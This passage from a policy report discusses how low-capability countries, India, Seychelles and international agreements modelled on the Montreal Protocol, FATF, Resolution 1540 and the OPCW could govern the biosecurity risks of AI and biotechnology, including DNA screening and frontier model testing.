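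ASEAN has done less on AI and biology so far. *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Singapore research school RSIS, recommends working through ASEAN's existing institutions, training people across the member states and agreeing on common principles for transparency. It also favours self-regulation, which may be the easiest part to agree on, but the DNA industry's record suggests that voluntary promises need outside checks. ASEAN's main advantage is that its members differ so much. Singapore takes part in international work on AI safety and could explain the results to neighbours with far less AI expertise, such as Cambodia.

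Frontier model testing is especially well suited to sharing among countries. Even Britain's well-funded AI Biosecurity Lab needs companies' permission to test their models. Computing is fairly cheap, but few experts can write realistic test questions and keep them secret, and they have to repeat the work whenever a company releases a new model.

A national institute for AI safety and biosecurity would be a poor use of money for most low-capability countries. A chatbot will give much the same help to a user in Accra as to one in London, so fifty national laboratories would mostly duplicate one another's work, and few of them could make a foreign company fix the problems they found. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* proposes such institutes for countries with AI investments, which makes sense for India.

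These countries could instead pay for a small regional office that reads companies' system cards and foreign test results, then tells ministries what has changed. There is a precedent in medicines regulation, where 12 African countries explicitly accept other authorities' approval decisions to speed up their own in an emergency. The office should still question foreign conclusions about what level of risk is acceptable. It could also test models in local languages, as Kenya has done with Kiswahili.

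### India and Seychelles

India is large enough to supply safeguards to other countries. Several of its existing rules apply to AI and biology, but Sarawagi and Namdeo find that each covers only part of the problem. The 2023 data protection law covers people's genetic data but not the use of AI to design new molecules. Medical ethics guidelines from the same year require humans to make important clinical decisions, but don't cover basic research. The government's 2025 AI guidelines treat AI as a dual-use technology relevant to national security, which allows officials to act on biology. Sarawagi and Namdeo want the expert committee on AI policy to include biosecurity specialists, and want India to be able to evaluate AI models for biological risk itself.

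The more ambitious idea is to offer safeguards as a service. Hindustan Times proposes that India help small suppliers and laboratories, at home and across the Global South, run free, open-source DNA screening software. Even with free software, they need salaried staff to connect it to the ordering system, judge the orders it flags, protect customers' secrets and keep records for auditors. India would provide hands-on support at an affordable price, much as its government built cheap public systems for digital identity and payments.

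Sharing staff through a service could save suppliers a lot of money, even when the software is free. In an invented example, a small supplier has 200 new customers a year and each check takes half an hour. That is 100 hours of work, far too little to justify hiring a specialist. Twenty such suppliers together would need 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the specialist cost $12,000 a year, each supplier would pay $600.

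India would first have to earn the trust of foreign customers and regulators. A domestic payment system needs only a domestic regulator, but a screening certificate is of little use if buyers abroad don't accept it. Indian biotechnology firms also compete with some potential customers, who may not want to send their DNA orders through an Indian service. Processing orders on the customer's own computers could reduce this problem. Hindustan Times also sensibly suggests that approvals should expire unless someone retests the system, and that the agency that helps suppliers should not also grade them.

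India can test the idea at home by requiring buyers, starting with publicly funded laboratories, to use only suppliers that meet a published standard. It could then present this example at the BWC's 2027 Review Conference. Hindustan Times says India should propose a common minimum standard there, along with help for developing countries to comply and mutual recognition of trusted assessments. India should act at home first because its screening rules may still be too vague for an auditor to check compliance.

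Seychelles, an island state with roughly 120,000 people, could not offer such a service and does not need to. It scores 49.4 out of 100 in NTI's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026), above the African average of 41.5. It has an emergency operations centre and, unlike 48 of the 54 African countries, an agency responsible for dual-use research. It also belongs to the Indian Ocean Commission, whose disease network helps members work together during outbreaks.

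These measures may work less well in a crisis than planned, and the agency has no specific law behind it. Even so, Seychelles has decided which officials are responsible, which many larger countries have not done. In a country this small, the same few officials probably have several other jobs, so a ready-made purchasing rule or a specialist from a neighbour would help them more than having to write another strategy.

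### A first-year plan

An imaginary country of 8 million people has one reference laboratory, three universities that order DNA from abroad, no DNA supplier and no frontier AI developer. The prime minister's office assigns two full-time officials to biosecurity.

| Months | Task | Sign that it is done |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Name the contact point and give its details to neighbours, the WHO and the universities' DNA suppliers | Someone answers a practice warning on a Sunday |
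| 2–4 | Use the WHO tool and list all laboratories that store dangerous pathogens, plus any DNA-printing machines | Ministries agree on one inventory and the five worst gaps |
| 4–6 | Make public laboratories buy DNA from suppliers that screen, and require screening on imported machines | Purchasing and customs offices use the new rules |
| 5–8 | Fix the reference laboratory's locks, access records and data backups | Staff can work for two days without the computer system |
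| 7–9 | Add risk questions to research grant and ethics forms, and train the reviewers | Reviewers have handled their first applications |
| 9–11 | Rehearse an outbreak of unknown cause with the police, hospitals and veterinarians | Each agency has a short list of things to fix |
| 10–12 | Send parliament a short bill on laboratories and pathogens, and repeat the WHO assessment | The bill includes a budget for inspectors |

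The purchasing rule needs to allow exceptions, because a university may depend on a local reseller that can't yet show whether its supplier screens orders. Officials could give the reseller six months to find out. They should also ask scientists how long their orders take now, since a rule that delays diagnostic tests during an outbreak would do more harm than good.

The year would cost $80,000, or one cent per person, at made-up but plausible prices of $15,000 for each of the two officials, $20,000 for workshops and the exercise, and $30,000 for laboratory repairs. Most of the inspectors' salaries would come later, after parliament passed the law. The country would also have to keep paying the two officials after the first year, because without them nobody would answer suppliers' calls.

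The plan leaves out a national AI testing laboratory and a new high-containment laboratory. A foreign donor might offer to build the high-containment laboratory, because buildings are easier to show to taxpayers than salaries are. The government should accept only if the offer includes money for trained staff, maintenance and inspections over many years. Without that money, the country could have a more dangerous laboratory at the end of the decade than it has now.

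## How could an agreement be broad and still work?

A country can name a contact point, list its laboratories and change its purchasing rules, and still depend on what happens abroad. Zambia, for example, needs foreign DNA suppliers to call its contact point, and it can't make an American or Chinese firm test a model. It needs an agreement with other states to get those calls and tests.

Every new member extends an agreement's coverage and makes the agreement harder to dismiss as a rich countries' club. But new members can also delay or weaken the text, as the BWC talks show, and poor states may accept duties they can't carry out. How much an agreement reduces the risk depends roughly on three numbers multiplied together. The figures below are invented.

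| Agreement | Share of the risk covered | Reduction if members obey | Duties carried out | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and strict | 60% | 80% | 90% | 43% |
| Broad and weak | 100% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Broad, with help for poor members | 95% | 70% | 80% | 53% |

A broad agreement can work better than a small one only if it keeps the other two numbers high. Four existing arrangements have tried to do this in different ways.

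### The Montreal Protocol: later deadlines, money and trade limits

The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave extra time to developing countries that used little of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. Rich countries had to stop making and using CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996, while the developing countries had until 2010.

Since 1991, the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has covered only the extra costs developing countries face in complying. If a refrigerator factory planned to spend $1 million on a new production line, and a line that doesn't use CFCs cost $1.3 million, the fund would pay the $300,000 difference. Developing and developed countries each have seven seats on the committee that approves the spending.

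The treaty limits trade with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. The treaty exempts non-members that can show they follow its rules.

The treaty also prevents a single member from blocking tighter limits on chemicals it already covers. Members can tighten these limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones, and the new limits then bind every member. Members normally agree on these changes by consensus, but a state that holds out knows it could be outvoted.

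All UN members have joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. By 2025 its Multilateral Fund had paid out $3.9 billion, and developing countries had eliminated more than 756,000 tonnes of the chemicals, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund had approved more than ten times as much money for larger users of the chemicals as for countries that use little. A biosecurity fund that worked this way would spend most of its money on countries with DNA suppliers and high-risk laboratories, which wouldn't always be the poorest.

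Members are now using the same system to cut HFCs under the Kigali Amendment of 2016. HFCs replaced the older chemicals but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets. The fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 developing countries, an average of about $1.9 million each.

Biosecurity lacks some of the ozone treaty's advantages. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and cheap substitutes were available. Scientists can also verify countries' claims by measuring the air, but no instrument can detect from a distance that a DNA supplier has stopped checking its customers. In the air, scientists have found more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and by-product of chemical manufacturing, than countries' reports can explain. In November 2026 the treaty's members asked for more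 research on this gap but couldn't agree on better licensing or measures against illegal trade.

### The Financial Action Task Force: a small group with a list

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, mostly through regional bodies.

Evaluators from other countries examine a jurisdiction's laws and how well it applies them. If it does badly, it usually gets about a year to improve. After that, FATF can put it on a "grey list" with an action plan, or put it on a "black list" and ask other countries to take precautions or countermeasures. No treaty backs the lists, but they work because banks treat customers from a listed country as riskier, which makes payments slower and loans more expensive.

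By 2024, FATF had publicly identified more than 100 jurisdictions, and roughly 80 of them had made the required reforms and left the process. Nigeria and South Africa left the grey list in October 2025 after more than two and a half years on it. Listing can therefore change laws and procedures, but it is much harder to show that it reduces money laundering, and it has not made North Korea comply.

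Patrick and Barton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggest a similar scheme for laboratories. A coalition of countries would classify jurisdictions by how well their laboratories meet criteria such as ISO 35001, the 2019 international standard for managing biological risks. This could put less pressure on laboratories than on banks, because almost every bank needs partners in New York or London, while a government laboratory may need nobody abroad. An unfavourable classification would hurt only if funders, suppliers or scientific partners acted on it.

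### Security Council Resolution 1540: binding on everyone

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member without each one signing. In April 2004 its 15 members unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires states to make it illegal for non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also track and secure related materials and control their export.

The Council thus did in one vote what might have taken treaty negotiators a decade. About 185 of the UN's 193 members have since submitted at least one report on what they have done. But by NTI's count, most African countries still had no biosecurity laws or regulations in 2026, although the resolution had bound them for 22 years.

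A lack of funding explains part of this. The resolution came with no equivalent of the ozone fund, only a committee that matches requests for help with willing donors. It also doesn't define the "appropriate effective" measures it calls for, so a ministry can't easily tell when it has done enough.

A similar resolution on AI would face a further problem, because either the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based, could veto it. The Council could therefore impose duties on Malawi without Malawi's consent, but it could not require model testing in the United States or China, where it would matter most, if either country objected.

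### The OPCW: inspectors in nearly every country

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. Patrick and Barton put its budget at $83.5 million and its staff at 500. The BWC's budget in 2023 was $2.1 million, about a fortieth as much.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger and their ordinary uses. Members declare the plants that make or use them above set amounts, and inspectors visit a selection. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year. A country with no such plants has much less to do. It passes a law, names a national authority and files its declarations.

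In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, had destroyed it. Universal membership did not prevent cheating. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons. Because the OPCW can decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, its members were able to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021. Members have been more timid about short-notice inspections, the treaty's most intrusive tool. Any member can demand an inspection of another, but none did so in the first 25 years.

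Biology would be harder to inspect, because so much depends on intent. Patrick and Barton imagine inspectors who find scientists in Belarus engineering a deadly virus, whose lead scientist says it is for a vaccine. Biological programmes also need much less space than chemical ones. AI models need even less, because a copy of a model's weights may be on a hard drive in any office.

### Choosing the parts

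The four arrangements answer the same questions differently.

| | Montreal Protocol | FATF | Resolution 1540 | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | All members | About 40 members | The Council's 15 members | All members |
| Who must follow them? | All members, with later deadlines for developing countries | Over 200 jurisdictions, under financial pressure | Every UN member | Members, according to the chemicals they have |
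| Who pays? | Richer members | Each jurisdiction | Each state, with some voluntary aid | Members, through compulsory dues |
| What do outsiders lose? | Trade in the controlled chemicals | Easy dealings with foreign banks | Nobody is outside | Trade in the most sensitive chemicals |
| Who sees sensitive findings? | Little is secret | Evaluators see the details, and the final reports are public | Reports are mostly public | Inspectors and authorised officials, under secrecy rules |

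The ozone treaty's voting rule looks like the best model for an agreement on AI and biology. Every member could help decide what the agreement requires, and updates would need majorities of both developer states and other states, so neither group could outvote the other and no single delegation could block a change. Technical thresholds would need to change more often, so members could leave those to an expert panel and keep the power to overrule it.

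Only this panel would see the confidential test questions and results. Other members would get its conclusion, for example that a model passed, failed or may go only to vetted users. They should elect the panel so that they have some reason to trust it. Smallpox inspections are a narrow precedent for this kind of trust. Patrick and Barton note that the WHO oversees biosafety and biosecurity inspections at the world's two official stores of smallpox virus, in Russia and the United States. If both governments can accept outside inspectors there, a limited check on a few AI models may be possible too.

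Non-members should lose things connected to the danger, such as the right to import DNA-printing machines. The market for synthetic DNA already gives large buyers some leverage of this kind. Vaccines, diagnostic tests and help during an outbreak should never be withheld, since that would make an outbreak worse for everyone. As in the ozone treaty, a non-member that follows the rules should be exempt from the restrictions.

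### Duties that depend on what a country hosts

Under tiered duties, a country's obligations depend on what is on its territory. All states must secure dangerous materials, but only states that host AI developers must test models. The OPCW already works much like this with chemical plants.

INHR's 2025 recommendations cover most of what such an agreement would need, including a national office that other governments can contact. But they are written for governments in general, so read literally, they mean that Guinea as well as the United States should build or oversee a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If the agreement had tiers of obligations, Guinea could skip that and spend the money on its laboratories.

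The table sketches an agreement for three kinds of country. Each column includes the duties in the columns to its right.

| | Home of a frontier developer | Country with DNA suppliers | Country with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Have models tested before release; report serious incidents | Make suppliers and makers of DNA-printing machines screen; take their reports | Ban biological weapons in national law; secure pathogens; run a contact point; buy DNA from suppliers that screen |
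| Time to comply | One year | Three years | One year for the contact point, five for the rest |
| Money | Pays into a fund | Gets help for small suppliers if it is poor | Gets the extra cost of complying if it is poor |
| Main benefit | Fewer places where someone can turn a dangerous design into DNA | Its suppliers can sell to all members | Warnings, a vote on the rules and supervised access to models |
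| If it doesn't comply | Members restrict purchases of its firms' models | Members stop buying from its suppliers | Extra help first, then limits on importing DNA-printing machines |

A country takes on more obligations when its circumstances change. If a frontier developer moved from California to a small island state, the island would have to arrange tests before the firm could release a model there. It could pay another member to run them. This would address the risk of firms moving to countries with lax rules, and would cost the island nothing until a firm arrived.

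Biological AI models need a separate tier with lighter rules. Universities would do a short risk assessment before releasing a model, and governments would refer the few worrying models to the expert panel.

To use made-up figures, a fund might give 100 countries $200,000 a year each for officials and exercises, 500 small DNA suppliers $20,000 each for screening, and 50 laboratories $500,000 each for repairs and security. That adds up to $55 million a year. The ozone treaty's members have just agreed to pay $360 million in new contributions over three years, or $120 million a year. The cost is therefore manageable if governments are willing to spend about half as much on AI and biology as they do on the ozone treaty.

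### Two proposals for biology and AI

Patrick and Barton would have governments keep working through the BWC while smaller coalitions adopt stricter rules that others could adopt later. Besides FATF, they point to a partnership that 40 states and the EU formed in 2018 to share information about chemical attacks and punish those responsible. A similar group could ensure consequences for using biological weapons, even when Russia or Iran blocks action in the BWC.

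A practical advantage of this approach is that the coalitions could start now. Patrick and Barton's ideal is instead a full international agency with the power to inspect high-risk laboratories. Kazakhstan's president proposed a biological safety agency in 2020, but creating one would require the United States, China and Russia to agree.

Patrick and Barton picture a coalition anchored by Western countries, though others could belong. The weakness is that a Western coalition would leave out China's DNA suppliers and its developers of open-weight models, and Beijing might treat the coalition's standards as another attempt at containment. On DNA and open models, the coalition would have to include China from the start. The coalition and the BWC also need a fund linking them. Otherwise poor countries would face the coalition's stricter standards with only the BWC's voluntary aid to help meet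 them.

The International Bio Funders Compact is an agreement for organisations that pay for biological research, and it does not involve governments. NTI and CEPI, the vaccine partnership, launched it in 2024. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) sets out five commitments. Signatories review the biosafety and biosecurity of projects before funding them, check afterwards that researchers follow good practice, draw up a plan, put someone in charge, and share what they learn. NTI suggests that the reviews also cover potentially harmful computational work, which would include some AI projects.

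The Compact's text is weaker than Butchello says. Butchello says it requires projects to have sufficient safeguards and provides money for them, but the text lists paying for safeguards as something a funder might "consider". The power to suspend a grant after a serious violation is also only an example. A funder could keep all five commitments and still leave a laboratory in Kampala to pay for its own safeguards, such as locks.

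Grant conditions are still a good idea because they can apply to scientists in any country without a vote in parliament, and the funder can cover the extra cost in the same grant. On a $200,000 grant to build a biological model, setting aside 3% would provide $6,000 for a risk assessment. The main problem is that few funders have joined. In August 2026, NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* still listed only three signatories: CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. The Compact won't change much unless large public funders join, and it can't reach governments or companies that pay for their own research.

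### Would listing punish the poor?

Countries with few officials are the most likely to fail an evaluation, and they may also be the least able to bear the consequences. In 2021 two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that being on FATF's grey list reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. That is a large penalty for administrative failings, and much of it falls on people who had no part in money laundering.

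FATF partly conceded the point in October 2024, when it changed its criteria to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries and countries with larger financial sectors. It now normally leaves the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk, and gives those that do two years to improve instead of one.

A biosecurity agreement could go further and list individual suppliers and laboratories, so that one careless company in Nairobi didn't harm every Kenyan biologist. It could also prohibit listing a poor country until the fund has paid for the missing safeguard and the country has had time to install it. These rules would answer most of the objection, though no treaty can stop some buyers from avoiding a whole country after reading about one bad supplier.

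### What if the money stops?

The ozone fund is encouraging because it has lasted for 35 years. The Multilateral Fund's budget rose from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026. But the latest round of talks disappointed developing countries. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that they would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Members agreed on $695 million, or 41–57% of that estimate, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

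In December 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency complained in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that the fund was spending too little of its money. The agency is a campaign group that wants faster action, but the amount left unspent supports its complaint. A fund can fail because donors don't pay or because it approves projects too slowly, and slow spending gives donors an excuse to pay less next time.

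Compulsory dues would be safer than the voluntary donations that now support cooperation under the BWC. Members could also agree that a poor country's costly duties lapse if the money doesn't arrive. The ozone treaty has a softer version of this rule, which says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on financial help. Letting duties lapse is fair and gives donors a reason to keep paying, but it doesn't keep a laboratory secure after they stop, so it only partly answers this objection. The cheapest measures, such as a contact point, should therefore never depend on foreign money.

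### Would access spread dangerous capabilities?

An agreement that offers technology in return for compliance could help a government that later decides to misuse that technology, as happened with nuclear energy. India used a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which received more peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. This pattern is worrying, although the help may not have been the cause, because governments that already wanted weapons may have sought more of it.

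The best way to avoid helping a weapons programme is to choose carefully what the agreement offers. Better diagnostics, disease surveillance and laboratory locks do little for such a programme. Access to an AI model can also be easier to take back than a reactor, as long as the model stays on its developer's servers. The agreement should therefore never promise to share the weights of a dangerous model.

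That works well for AI but less well for people. A virologist who learns advanced techniques on a funded course keeps those skills if the government changes. But the same training helps the country stop outbreaks, and most poor countries have far too few virologists. For nearly all of them, the benefit clearly outweighs the risk, but a few governments will give grounds for suspicion, and somebody will have to refuse to train their scientists. The old dispute over who may refuse an export would then resume within the new agreement.

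### Would the leading states bind themselves?

A country with neither an AI developer nor a DNA supplier can carry out all its duties under an agreement and still be exposed to an untested American or Chinese model. Chesterman doubts that good design can solve this. He argues that showing why the world needs AI governance doesn't explain why the states and companies that could create it would do so. He recalls that when governments discussed the matter at a UN summit in 2024, they didn't want an ambitious institution and were even less willing to fund one. He thinks major changes to global institutions usually require a crisis.

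The ozone treaty could enter into force only after countries that together used at least two-thirds of the ozone-depleting chemicals had ratified it, so small countries didn't have to act before the big ones. An AI agreement could similarly wait until the countries where most frontier developers are based have ratified it. This would protect poorer countries from a one-sided deal, but it would give the leading AI countries no new reason to sign.

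The chemical weapons precedent is only partly encouraging. The United States and Russia accepted OPCW inspections after both had decided that they could do without chemical weapons, whereas the United States and China both regard advanced AI as a source of national strength. Washington and Beijing might still accept a narrow duty to test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, because neither gains when a terrorist gets that help. So far, the two governments have agreed only to talk, and American firms have signed only a voluntary accord.

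This objection has no good reply. Poorer countries could threaten to withhold their cooperation, but they would suffer first if a supplier's warning went unanswered or a laboratory stayed insecure. A sensible agreement would therefore let the duties on laboratories, contact points and DNA suppliers take effect without the leading AI states, and keep the duty to test models ready for when those states are willing to accept it.
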